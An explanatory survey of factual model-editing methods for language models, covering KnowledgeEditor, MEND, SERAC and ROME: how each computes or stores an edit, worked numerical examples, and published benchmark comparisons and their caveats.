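# KnowledgeEditor and its successors in model editing: MEND, SERAC, ROME and MEMIT

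## How KnowledgeEditor works and what its authors tested

Model editing means changing a trained model's answer on one fact, and on rewordings of that fact, while leaving its other behaviour unchanged. A language model learns facts during training and stores them in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Some of these facts are wrong from the start and others go out of date. Retraining the whole model can correct them, but it is slow and expensive, so it is hardly worth doing for a single wrong answer.

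KnowledgeEditor was an early attempt to train a second neural network to make such corrections. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) illustrated it with BART, a text-to-text network they had fine-tuned to answer questions from memory. The model answered "Namibia" when asked "What is the capital of Namibia?" After one edit, it answered "Windhoek", gave the same answer to a reworded question, and kept its answers about other facts. De Cao and colleagues presented the method at the EMNLP conference in November 2021, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still lists it among the field's learned editors.

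### What earlier methods left unsolved

Fine-tuning is the obvious way to change one of a model's answers, but it can also change others, because each weight takes part in many facts. A training program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from giving the wanted answer. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The program moves the weights a little against the gradient and repeats the process until the model gives the wanted answer.

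Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, measured how much changing some facts by fine-tuning damages a model's recall of others. After they fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, on the facts in their test, it got 50.5% of them right. They then changed 32 facts by fine-tuning further on those alone, one layer at a time. The model got about 80% of the changed facts right, but its accuracy on the rest fell to between 0.4% and 15%, depending on the layer.

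Ideally, an editing method would limit how much the loss on the other facts may rise. Zhu and colleagues formulated that limit but judged that enforcing it would take too much computation, since it involves checking all the other facts during each edit. They limited the distance between the old and new weights instead. This helped a good deal. With the last layer edited, the model got 77.8% of the changed facts right and still got 43.4% of the rest right. But distance in weights is a poor measure of difference in behaviour, because a tiny change to certain weights can alter many outputs. The best layer to edit also varied with the number of facts and the model's earlier training, so it had to be searched for in each new case.

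In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) trained the model itself to be easier to edit. They added two terms to the usual loss, which measure whether a few gradient steps achieve an edit and how much the edit disturbs other outputs. On a small image-classification task, edits shifted the test error by an average of 0.86 percentage points, compared with 1.77 for a model with ordinary training. De Cao and colleagues objected that the method requires special training of the base model that takes a lot of computation, that its results depend on many hand-set values, and that it penalizes disturbance without bounding it. The first objection is slightly overstated, because Sinitsin and colleagues also took image classifiers that were already trained and made them editable in under 48 hours on one graphics card. However, they did not try this on a large pre-trained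 language model, and their method still changes the base model.

KnowledgeEditor leaves the base model unchanged until there is something to edit. It also limits changes to the model's outputs, an approach that Zhu and colleagues had set aside. It does the computation for this limit once, while training the editor, instead of at every edit.

### From an edit to a weight change

BERT and BART are both transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, or MLP layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. Most of the weights in both parts are in matrices. In the attention part, the query and key matrices determine how much each position draws on every other position, and the value matrix determines what information it receives.

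KnowledgeEditor is a hyper-network, the term Ha, Dai and Le (2016) introduced in *HyperNetworks* for a network that generates another network's weights. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), early hyper-networks mostly produced complete weights for small networks. This quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Ha and colleagues saved memory by generating one scaling factor for each row of an existing matrix. KnowledgeEditor similarly reduces what it has to generate by outputting only a change to the weights and building most of that change from the gradient.

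An edit consists of an input x, the model's present answer y and the new answer a. The editor joins the three texts with separators and feeds them to a bidirectional LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence word by word in both directions. A small feed-forward network condenses the result into a single vector. From that vector, five more small networks produce, for each weight matrix W with n rows and m columns, two vectors of length m (α and β), two of length n (γ and δ) and one number, η. The change to the matrix is then

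ΔW = σ(η) · (A ⊙ ∇W + B), where A = γ softmax(α)ᵀ and B = δ softmax(β)ᵀ.

Here ∇W is the gradient of the loss for the new answer, and ⊙ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry. The mask A rescales the gradient, and the offset B adds a term that does not depend on the gradient. The function σ squeezes η into a number between 0 and 1, which acts as a gate. When it is near 0, the matrix barely changes. Softmax turns a vector into positive numbers that sum to one. The published paper prints the two outer products as softmax(α)γᵀ and softmax(β)δᵀ, which have m rows and n columns, so they are transposed above to match the shape of W.

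The editor needs to output only 3,073 numbers to specify a change to all 589,824 entries of a 768-by-768 matrix. Even so, it has 54 million weights for BERT and 67 million for BART, about half as many as the model it edits.

A small example shows what the mask does to the gradient. Let the gradient have rows (4, 2) and (1, 3). Let the row factors γ be (1, −1), the column factors softmax(α) be (0.9, 0.1), the gate 0.5 and the offset zero. The mask then has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.9, −0.1). Entry-by-entry multiplication gives (3.6, 0.2) and (−0.9, −0.3), and the gate halves these:

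| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 of ΔW | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 of ΔW | −0.45 | −0.15 |

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. The mask has rank 1, since its second row is the first with the sign reversed. The weight change has rank 2, because neither of its rows is a multiple of the other. Masks like this one stretch, shrink or flip whole rows and columns of the gradient, which leaves the gradient's rank unchanged as long as no scaling factor is zero.

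In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, which introduced the rival editor MEND, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) suspected that a "rank-1 constraint" in KnowledgeEditor caused its failure on longer answers. That constraint applies to the mask and the offset, not to the weight change. The same paper shows that the gradient of an MLP matrix is a sum of rank-1 terms, one per token (a word or piece of a word), so a ten-token text can yield a change of rank ten or so. KnowledgeEditor cannot treat those ten terms differently, since one mask rescales them all. That may still be a handicap, but a less severe one than a rank-1 update would be.

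### Training the editor

For each training edit, the editor proposes new weights θ′ = θ + Δθ. Training adjusts the editor's own weights to lower the loss on the new answer, subject to a limit on how far the outputs for other inputs may move:

minimize L(θ′; x, a), subject to C(θ, θ′) ≤ m.

When paraphrases of x are available, the loss also sums over them. The editor receives only x, so it needs no paraphrases during an edit.

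The quantity C uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For an unrelated input x′, it is the sum, over all possible outputs c, of p(c) · log(p(c)/p′(c)), where p comes from the original model and p′ from the edited one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the original model gives "true" a probability of 90%, the divergence is about 0.04 when the edited model gives it 80% and about 0.37 when the edited model gives it 50%. The edited model can therefore exceed the limit without changing any answer. De Cao and colleagues intended this because they wanted to preserve the probabilities as well as the answers, for applications that use them.

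Nobody can solve such a problem exactly for a large network. De Cao and colleagues used Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the limit into the quantity being minimized:

minimize over the editor, and maximize over λ ≥ 0: L + λ(C − m).

The multiplier λ grows while C exceeds m, which increases the penalty for disturbance, and shrinks once C is below m. At each step, they estimated C from a random sample of other inputs. BART can produce endlessly many answers, so for BART they used a list of likely ones.

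The margin m is hard to choose because the editor may never learn to make edits if m starts too small. Training therefore began with a loose margin and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of validation edits succeeded. The margin fell from 0.1 to 0.001 for fact-checking and from 0.001 to 0.00001 for question answering.

After relaxation, KnowledgeEditor adds a weighted KL term to a loss, as the method of Sinitsin and colleagues does. KnowledgeEditor adjusts the weight automatically to meet a stated target, whereas Sinitsin and colleagues set it by hand. Neither method guarantees anything about a particular edit.

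### The tests on FEVER and zsRE

De Cao and colleagues used four metrics. Success rate is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer. Equivalence accuracy, which later papers usually call generalization, is the share of paraphrases that also get the new answer. Retain accuracy, or specificity, is the share of other inputs on which the edited model still gives its original answer, right or wrong. Performance deterioration is the proportional drop in test accuracy.

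An edit can do well on one of the last two measures and badly on the other. Fine-tuned BART answered only 22.1% of its test questions correctly, so an edit could replace thousands of wrong answers with other wrong answers and barely affect its accuracy. Fine-tuning all of BART's layers had roughly this effect, changing nearly a third of the predictions while accuracy fell by 4.5%.

The fact-checking test used BERT-base and FEVER, a collection of claims that a model must label true or false. The question-answering test used BART-base, which has 139 million weights, and zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction). The authors made a new split of zsRE so that the same kinds of question appeared in training and validation. One FEVER edit reproduced by Mitchell and colleagues makes the model accept "Nepal borders France". The edit is then tested on a rewording, "Nepal is bordered by France", and an unrelated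 claim, "Belgium is made up of three regions". A zsRE edit makes the model place Mount Andrews in South America and is tested on an unrelated question about a character in *EastEnders*.

For FEVER, the new answer was the opposite label. For zsRE, it was one of the answers BART had ranked just below its first choice. This keeps the targets plausible, so one place replaces another, but the model already gave them a fair probability, which makes the edit easier than one to an answer with very low probability. The authors produced paraphrases by translating each input into German and back, and discarded any that changed the original model's answer, which will have removed some hard rewordings.

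The main results, in percent, with zsRE generalization on the machine-made paraphrases:

| Method | FEVER success | FEVER retained | FEVER generalization | zsRE success | zsRE retained | zsRE generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100 | 99.44 | 42.24 | 98.68 | 91.43 | 89.86 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100 | 86.95 | 95.58 | 100 | 67.55 | 97.77 |
| Zhu and colleagues, all layers | 100 | 94.07 | 83.30 | 80.65 | 95.56 | 76.41 |
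| KnowledgeEditor with a weight-distance limit | 99.10 | 45.10 | 99.01 | 99.10 | 46.66 | 97.16 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.80 | 98.14 | 82.69 | 94.65 | 98.73 | 86.50 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on paraphrases | 98.50 | 98.55 | 95.25 | 94.12 | 98.56 | 91.20 |

KnowledgeEditor does not score best on every measure, but it scores badly on none. Fine-tuning the first layer preserves more of the model's predictions on FEVER, but its edits carry over to fewer than half of the paraphrases. On zsRE, the same baseline is competitive, with more successful edits than KnowledgeEditor but about seven points less retention. Part of the gap in success comes from the set-up, since fine-tuning could take up to 100 steps and KnowledgeEditor took one. When the authors let KnowledgeEditor repeat an edit until it worked, success rose to 100% on FEVER and 99.23% on zsRE, and retention fell by less than a point on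 each.

To compare methods across all four metrics, the authors drew 1,000 random sets of weights for the scores. The fullest version of KnowledgeEditor, with paraphrases and repeated edits, beat the baselines in about 97% of the draws on fact-checking and 88% on question answering. The ranking therefore depends little on how the metrics are weighted, but these percentages don't measure how much the results would vary if the experiment were repeated.

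The fourth row gives the most informative comparison. That editor has the same architecture but limits weight distance instead of KL divergence, and it kept fewer than half of the original predictions on either task. The objective therefore seems to protect the other facts more than the LSTM or the mask does. However, a tighter limit might have done less damage, since Zhu and colleagues had found that the outcome depends heavily on how much distance is allowed.

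Training on paraphrases helped most on FEVER, where generalization had been weakest, raising it from 82.69% to 95.25%. FEVER's training and test paraphrases came from the same translation system, which probably inflates the result. On the human-written paraphrases in zsRE, the gain was smaller, from 92.06% to 94.53%. All of these figures may be slightly high because they come from validation data, which the authors had also used to tighten the margin and choose the final editor.

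### The editor as a probe

De Cao and colleagues also suggested using a trained editor to probe how a model encodes facts, by looking at which weights the editor changes. De Cao's doctoral thesis, *Entity Centric Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2024), places the method under the question of how to interpret and control a model's knowledge.

In BART, the gradient was largest in the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer. Fine-tuning changed all layers almost evenly. KnowledgeEditor mostly changed a small set of components, mainly the attention query and key matrices, although the training objective did not reward concentrated changes. The authors found this surprising. The editor seemed to change facts more by altering where the model attends than by altering what it retrieves from there.

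The gradient is clearly important to the editor. An early version without it learned about ten times more slowly on FEVER, and on zsRE it never got past 75% success and 50% retention. Yet the finished updates have almost no directional relation to the gradient, with a cosine similarity of about −0.02 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). The authors noted that similarities tend towards zero in very large spaces, which could hide a real relation, but that can't be the whole explanation because fine-tuning had a similarity of 0.45 with the gradient in the same space.

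These results may not show where the model stores facts. The probe shows one way of changing an answer that satisfies the training objective, and there may be many others. Fine-tuning BART's first layer alone changed 98.68% of the answers, but few would take this as evidence that the layer stores nearly all the facts. Later evidence leans towards the MLP layers. Mitchell and colleagues got better results from editing those than from editing attention, and the causal-tracing experiments behind ROME also support this view. De Cao and colleagues called their own analysis very limited and left a proper investigation to others.

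### Limits of the design

Both test models were small, even for 2021, and each had been fine-tuned for one task with short answers. An editor works only with the model it was trained on. Training one took about a day for BERT and three days for BART on four graphics cards, while fine-tuning BERT for fact-checking had taken ten minutes. Training an editor is therefore worthwhile only for someone who expects to make many edits.

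Yet the experiments cover only one edit at a time. Repeating an edit until it succeeds is not the same as making a different edit to an already edited model. The authors did not train the editor for more than one update, though they mentioned this as a possible extension.

The check on damage is also narrow. It samples other inputs from the same dataset, most of which are unrelated to the edited fact. An edit about Namibia's capital could spoil the model's answers about Namibia's currency, or about the capitals of its neighbours, and hardly affect the average. The training objective can also discourage changes that should follow from an edit. De Cao and colleagues defined the task so that a prediction may change if the revised fact influences it, but the KL limit applies to every sampled input except the edited one. If the model had also been wrong about which country has Windhoek as its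 capital, and that question was in the sample, training would push the editor to preserve the mistake.

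## Comparisons with later trained editors: MEND and SERAC

Peter Hase, Mona Diab and colleagues tested KnowledgeEditor on questions its authors had left open: how it handles a series of edits, and how an edit affects other facts about the same subject and facts that follow from the edited one. They released the study in November 2021 as *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* and published it in 2023 as *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, with the same single-edit results.

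### A direct study of KnowledgeEditor

The experiments used models about as large as the original ones: RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, for true-or-false claims, and BART-base for questions with text answers. For each dataset, Hase and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of the model from different random seeds and trained two editors for each copy. Both editors had KnowledgeEditor's architecture, but one kept the original training objective while the other used a revised objective called SLAG, for "sequential, local and generalizing" updates.

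De Cao and colleagues had repeated edits only at test time. SLAG includes the repeated steps in training, so the editor learns to make several small changes instead of one large one. The target answers differ too. Instead of BART's runner-up answers, Hase and colleagues used the correct answer whenever the model was wrong, because people mostly want an editor for fixing mistakes, and a random other answer when the model was right. For each edit, SLAG minimizes

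λ₁L(edit) + λ₂L(paraphrases) + λ₃L(implied statements) + λ₄KL(same-subject facts) + λ₅KL(random facts).

Here L is the loss on the wanted answer, and KL is the divergence between the outputs before and after the edit. Hase and colleagues tuned these terms separately for each dataset, and used a term only if the dataset had examples for it. To train for a series of edits, SLAG applies each edit to the model produced by the previous one and adds up the losses. It treats the weights left by earlier edits as fixed, so a longer series needs no more memory.

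These are the single-edit results, in percent, on the two datasets with text answers. Each question in Wikidata5m, a collection of facts, names an entity and a relation.

| Dataset and method | Success | Paraphrases | Same-subject answers retained | All answers retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, ordinary optimizer | 99.36 | 94.44 | – | 74.73 |
| zsRE, KnowledgeEditor | 84.73 | 89.26 | – | 71.55 |
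| zsRE, SLAG | 94.29 | 94.71 | – | 80.48 |
| Wikidata5m, ordinary optimizer | 98.05 | 68.78 | 41.46 | 58.62 |
| Wikidata5m, KnowledgeEditor | 74.57 | 58.05 | 40.84 | 53.58 |
| Wikidata5m, SLAG | 87.59 | 80.70 | 47.85 | 63.51 |

KnowledgeEditor did much worse on zsRE than in its original test, where it retained over 98% of BART's answers. It also did worse than the ordinary optimizer, which is fine-tuning with settings chosen for each dataset. Some of the drop probably comes from a mismatch between training and test. KnowledgeEditor was trained on runner-up answers but had to insert correct ones, to which a model that gets the question wrong may assign a very low probability. This mismatch can't arise on FEVER, where a claim has only two possible labels. KnowledgeEditor succeeded on 99.98% of edits there and retained 98.28% of answers.

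The Wikidata5m results confirm that checking random facts misses some of the damage from an edit. The dataset pairs each question with another about the same entity. For example, if the edit concerns the awards that the chemist Mary Good received, the second question asks where she was educated. KnowledgeEditor preserved 40.84% of the answers to these second questions, compared with 53.58% of answers overall. The other methods show a similar gap.

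To test whether edits carry over to implied statements, Hase and colleagues used LeapOfThought, a dataset that pairs claims such as "A viper is a vertebrate" with consequences such as "A viper has a brain". After an edit to the first claim, models edited with KnowledgeEditor judged 74.48% of the consequences correctly, compared with 72.48% for the ordinary optimizer and 75.50% for SLAG. The margins of error are over four points, so these results don't show which method is better. Even before editing, the models agreed with 85.6% of the direct consequences of their answers but with only 16.5% of the contrapositives (if a viper had no brain, it would not be a vertebrate). An edit is unlikely to carry over to a related statement if the model doesn't already connect the two.

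KnowledgeEditor did worst on a series of edits, where Hase and colleagues report that it "almost totally fails". One likely reason is that an editor works only with the model it was trained on, and the first edit has already changed that model. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) lists this dependence on the starting weights as a limitation of KnowledgeEditor, MEND and the later editor MALMEN.

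Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, summarized the study as finding that KnowledgeEditor fails beyond a few edits and that an improved objective reaches ten. That is broadly right, but the ten edits were made one after another, not in one batch. The comparison at ten edits also leaves out the original objective, so it does not establish how many edits the published KnowledgeEditor can take. Both learned editors in the comparison used SLAG, one trained on single edits and the other on series of ten. Training on a series recovered much of the lost performance, so a good part of the problem was the training, not the architecture.

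### How MEND turns a gradient into an edit

Hase and colleagues kept KnowledgeEditor's architecture and changed its training. MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which *Fast Model Editing at Scale* introduced a month earlier, mainly changes the architecture. Its editor's input is a losslessly compressed form of the gradient and does not include the text of the edit.

For one token of the edit, an MLP layer with a d × d weight matrix W receives a vector u and computes z = Wu. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, then gives an error signal δ, which measures how the loss changes with each entry of z. The entry of W in row i and column j affects only the ith entry of z, in proportion to the jth entry of u. Its gradient is therefore δᵢuⱼ, and the gradient of the whole matrix is the outer product δuᵀ. If u is (2, 1) and δ is (3, −1), the gradient has rows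 (6, 3) and (−2, −1).

So all d² entries of the gradient follow from the 2d entries of u and δ. MEND joins the two vectors and passes them to a small network, which returns new vectors ũ and δ̃ of the same lengths. It repeats this for every token and adds up the new outer products. The edited matrix is

W′ = W − α Σ δ̃ũᵀ,

where the sum runs over the tokens and α is a learned step size for the layer.

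In a large model with d = 10,000, the gradient of one matrix has 100 million entries. Even a linear map from all of them to a single outer product would need 2d³ weights, or two trillion. MEND instead takes 20,000 numbers as input and outputs 20,000. It also factorizes its own weight matrices through a narrow middle layer, which keeps the number of weights proportional to d. All matrices of the same shape share one editor network, with small adjustments for each layer.

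At the start of training, the network returns u and δ unchanged, so MEND begins as ordinary gradient descent and learns to improve on it. The loss combines the error on a reworded version of the edit with a KL penalty on other, randomly chosen inputs. Unlike KnowledgeEditor, MEND gives the two terms a fixed relative weight.

### MEND against KnowledgeEditor

The MEND team ran both editors on seven models. For the two smallest question-answering and fact-checking tests, they used the BART and BERT models that De Cao and colleagues had released. They also added a generation test based on Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles. Each edit in this test makes the model continue a passage with ten specific tokens written by another model. Edit success in the table below is average accuracy on the edit and its rewordings. For Wikitext, the same passage with its beginning cut off serves as the rewording.

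| Model | Weights | Test | Fine-tuning | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | FEVER | 0.76 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| BART-base | 139 million | zsRE | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| distilGPT-2 | 82 million | Wikitext | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | Wikitext | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Wikitext | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | zsRE | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
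| T5-XXL | 11 billion | zsRE | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

KnowledgeEditor was nearly as good as MEND on its original tasks and models. It failed everywhere else, and almost completely on the four large models. On GPT-Neo, its failed edits still raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by 0.137, while MEND's successful edits raised it by 0.057.

These seem to be two separate failures. The Wikitext result must be due to the task or to something about the way distilGPT-2 generates text, because distilGPT-2 is smaller than BERT or BART, so size can't be the cause. Long answers can't explain the T5 results, because zsRE has short answers and KnowledgeEditor had handled the same dataset on BART. Size is the obvious explanation, but it was not the only difference. The new answers for zsRE come from BART's lower-ranked predictions, so they were plausible alternatives for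 BART but not necessarily for T5. The T5 models had also learned to answer questions from a different dataset, Natural Questions.

### Why did KnowledgeEditor fail?

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* offers two main explanations, both as hypotheses. The first is that KnowledgeEditor's network takes the text of the edit as input, so it has to learn how words relate to millions of individual weights. MEND starts from the gradient, which already indicates which weights matter for the answer. KnowledgeEditor uses the gradient only at the end, when it multiplies the gradient by a mask that the network computed without it.

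This is plausible, and it might explain the failure on large models, where the network has more and larger matrices to learn about. But the experiments don't isolate it, because they didn't test a version of KnowledgeEditor whose network takes the gradient as an input, or a version of MEND that works from text.

The second explanation is the rank-1 constraint, which applies to KnowledgeEditor's mask and offset but not to its whole weight change. Using one mask for all tokens could matter more for ten-token answers than for short ones, which fits the distilGPT-2 result. This explanation accounts much less well for a score of 0.03 on T5-XL.

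MEND's ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, give more reason for caution. Without input normalization, MEND's success on Wikitext with distilGPT-2 fell from 0.86 to 0.02, well below KnowledgeEditor's 0.25. When MEND's network started from random weights instead of copying the gradient, it scored 0.27. Both versions still read the gradient and made a separate change for each token. On zsRE with BART, they scored 0.97 and 0.94. Success on Wikitext generation therefore depends on training details that matter little on short-answer tests, and KnowledgeEditor might have failed for a similar reason.

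The comparison also restricted every method to the same MLP matrices, those in the last three blocks of the GPT models and BERT and in the last two encoder and decoder blocks of BART and T5. De Cao and colleagues had let KnowledgeEditor edit any of the weights, and on BART it had mostly changed attention queries and keys, especially in the bottom layer.

The restriction makes the editors easier to compare, and it did little harm on BERT and BART, where KnowledgeEditor still scored 0.95 and 0.98. MEND also worked better on MLP layers. When it edited attention matrices instead, its success fell from 0.88 to 0.54 on GPT-J and from 0.88 to 0.63 on T5-XL. But those tests used the same late blocks, and the published figures are for MEND alone, so they don't show how KnowledgeEditor would do on a large model with its original choice of weights.

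There are smaller differences too. The team used the released KnowledgeEditor code but changed how it estimates the KL limit. They trained the editor with one learning rate, but chose fine-tuning's learning rate to suit the model. None of this makes it likely that the published method would have worked well on GPT-J. A 1% success rate is very poor when plain fine-tuning reaches 80%, but it may mean that the editor's training broke down, in which case it would be weak evidence of what the architecture can do at best.

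### Edits in batches

MEND handles a batch by computing each weight change separately and adding them together. The team tested this on zsRE with BART, against the method of Sinitsin and colleagues, training a new editor for each batch size:

| Edits at once | Sinitsin and colleagues' success | MEND's success | MEND's loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.005 |
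| 25 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.011 |
| 75 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.011 |
| 125 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.012 |

KnowledgeEditor was not in this comparison, so the table does not show how well it performs. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, MALMEN later extended the approach to thousands of edits at once and did much better than MEND at that scale.

Single edits with MEND could also wrongly affect answers to other questions. After MEND edited a T5 model to answer that Opel makes the Astra, the model also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf.

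High scores on the ordinary zsRE test, including KnowledgeEditor's, may reflect little more than the ability to recognize a reworded question. The MEND paper compares MEND with a simple cache, which stores the model's internal representation of the edited question and returns the new answer whenever another question has a similar representation. On zsRE, the cache scored over 0.99, slightly more than MEND, with the same loss of accuracy. It scored 0.32 on a harder version of zsRE, where MEND scored 0.66, and almost zero on Wikitext.

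### SERAC: keeping edits outside the model

In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) built a trained editor around such a memory. Their method, SERAC, stores each edit as text and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. When a query arrives, a classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to it. If the highest probability is at least one half, SERAC passes the query and that edit to a separate small model, the counterfactual model, which answers as if the edit were true. Otherwise, the base model answers.

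The classifier and the counterfactual model are trained separately, on examples of queries that an edit should and should not affect. Neither needs access to the base model. The same SERAC editor therefore scored almost identically on T5 models of several sizes, whereas KnowledgeEditor and MEND need new training for every model. The order of the edits doesn't matter, because each one is a separate entry in the memory.

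Mitchell and colleagues also wrote harder tests. One adds questions whose answers follow from the edit. After an edit naming Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister, for example, the model should be able to answer where Boris Johnson is prime minister. The same test checks for damage on similar questions instead of random ones, so an edit about the USS Lawrence comes with a question about the USS Sumner. A fact-checking test uses sentences from Wikipedia revisions as edits. After an edit saying that Idaho had 50 confirmed coronavirus cases on March 23, the model should accept that it had fewer than 70 before March 24. In a dialogue test, the edit is an instruction, such as to be negative about bananas.

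Edit success with ten simultaneous edits, or five for dialogue, was:

| Test | Fine-tuning | Cache | Sinitsin and colleagues | MEND | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.572 | 0.944 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.986 |
| Harder zsRE | 0.321 | 0.515 | 0.509 | 0.478 | 0.913 |
| Fact-checking | 0.601 | 0.565 | 0.594 | 0.598 | 0.877 |
| Dialogue | – | – | 0.502 | 0.494 | 0.991 |

All the methods except SERAC were close to chance on fact-checking and dialogue. SERAC's advantage depends on its counterfactual model as well as its memory. In a version without the counterfactual model, the classifier still found the relevant edit, but the base model had to answer with that edit added to its prompt. This version scored only 0.278 on the harder zsRE test. Unlike the counterfactual model, the base model had not learned to use such a prompt.

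KnowledgeEditor was not among the baselines, although the first test uses the zsRE task of De Cao and colleagues and the fact-checking test uses their BERT model. Mitchell and colleagues include KnowledgeEditor in their criticism of editors that depend on gradients, but their experiments support that criticism only with results for MEND and the method of Sinitsin and colleagues. It would be surprising if KnowledgeEditor had done well on these tests, but the results don't show how it would have scored.

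On the ordinary zsRE task, SERAC took up to 75 edits at once with hardly any decline. At 75 edits, MEND and the method of Sinitsin and colleagues changed a larger share of unrelated answers than the share of edits that succeeded. MEND's earlier score of 0.78 at 75 edits seems to conflict with this, but it came from a very different test. The later test used T5-large instead of BART-base, and its editors had trained on batches of one or ten edits, not 75. It also counted every changed answer as damage, including changes from one wrong answer to another, while the earlier test counted only lost accuracy. Such choices can make the same editor look quite capable or nearly useless at 75 edits, and they affect the verdicts on KnowledgeEditor just as much.

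SERAC's weak point is the classifier. On the harder zsRE test, it recognized 98.5% of simple rewordings but only 85.5% of the implied questions. When it misses one, the user gets the old answer. Sending an unrelated question to the counterfactual model can do more harm, because that small model is good at applying edits but has little other knowledge. It answered 12.3% of questions unrelated to the edit correctly, and only 4.2% of those that merely looked similar to it. The classifier misrouted just 3.3% of the similar-looking questions, so few users would notice.

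The classifier did worse on fact-checking, where it misrouted 29.4% of the claims that resembled an edit but whose answers should not have changed. Many of these claims differ from the edit only in a number, such as 105,000 deaths instead of 111,000, and a classifier that condenses each sentence into a single vector before comparing them can easily lose that difference. A slower classifier that processes the edit and the query together cut the share of wrongly changed answers from 24.7% to 7.4%.

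## CounterFact, ROME and MEMIT: tests tied to where facts are stored

KnowledgeEditor, MEND and SERAC learn from examples how to make an edit, but ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) needs no such training. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, first looked for the layers a model uses to recall a fact, then computed a weight change that writes a new fact into one of them. Researchers call this approach locate-then-edit. The same paper introduced CounterFact, a harder editing test, and reported KnowledgeEditor's results on it.

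### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs a model several times on one prompt, such as "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of". In the clean run, the model predicts "soccer", and the method records the output of every layer at every token. In the corrupted run, the method adds random noise to the vectors that represent the name, which lowers the probability of "soccer". It then repeats the corrupted run but restores one recorded vector, at one token and one layer. If the probability recovers, that vector carries information the model needs for its answer. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the information passes.

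The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and 1,000 facts that it completed correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. Restoring a vector in a late layer at the end of the prompt raised this probability a lot, as one would expect so close to the model's output. The new finding was that restoring a single vector much earlier, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, also had a strong effect. At the best layer, this raised the average to 15.0%, recovering about a third of the loss.

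Each of these vectors combines MLP and attention outputs, so Meng and colleagues also restored the two separately. Restoring one layer's MLP output made almost no difference, so they restored ten layers at a time. Restoring MLP outputs had the most effect at the subject's last token, in a window around layer 17, where it gave 15.0% again. Restoring attention outputs had the most effect at the end of the prompt, around layer 32, where it gave 16.5%.

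In a further test, they froze the MLP parts at the subject's last token in their noisy state. Restoring a vector in a low layer then no longer helped, but restoring one in a higher layer still did. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to turn a representation of the subject into facts about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. The subject's last token isn't always the important one. When the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the important token was in "Mitsubishi".

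### How ROME writes a fact into one matrix

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector k. The second, W, turns k into the layer's output. ROME treats W as a store of key-value pairs, in which the key k identifies a subject and the value Wk encodes facts about that subject.

To find the key for a subject, ROME puts the name after each of 20 short random texts, runs the model on them and averages k at the name's last token. On GPT-2 XL it does this in layer 18. To find the value, it adjusts the layer's output vector by gradient descent, leaving the weights unchanged, until substituting that vector makes the model give the new answer. A KL penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower after an edit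 that places it in Rome.

With the new key k\* and value v\* fixed, the change to the matrix has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia. The formula gives the matrix that returns v\* for k\* and changes the outputs for those other keys as little as possible, measured by squared error.

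A small example shows what C does. Suppose keys have two entries and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so ordinary text uses the first entry of the key more heavily. Let the new key k\* be (1, 1), and suppose the first entry of its output has to rise by 5 while the second stays the same. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and Λ is (5, 0) divided by 1.25, or (4, 0). The first row of W changes by (1, 4), and the second row stays the same. The first entry of the output rises by the full 5 for the new key, but by only 1 for (1, 0), a more common kind of key. Without C, it would rise by 2.5 for (1, 0).

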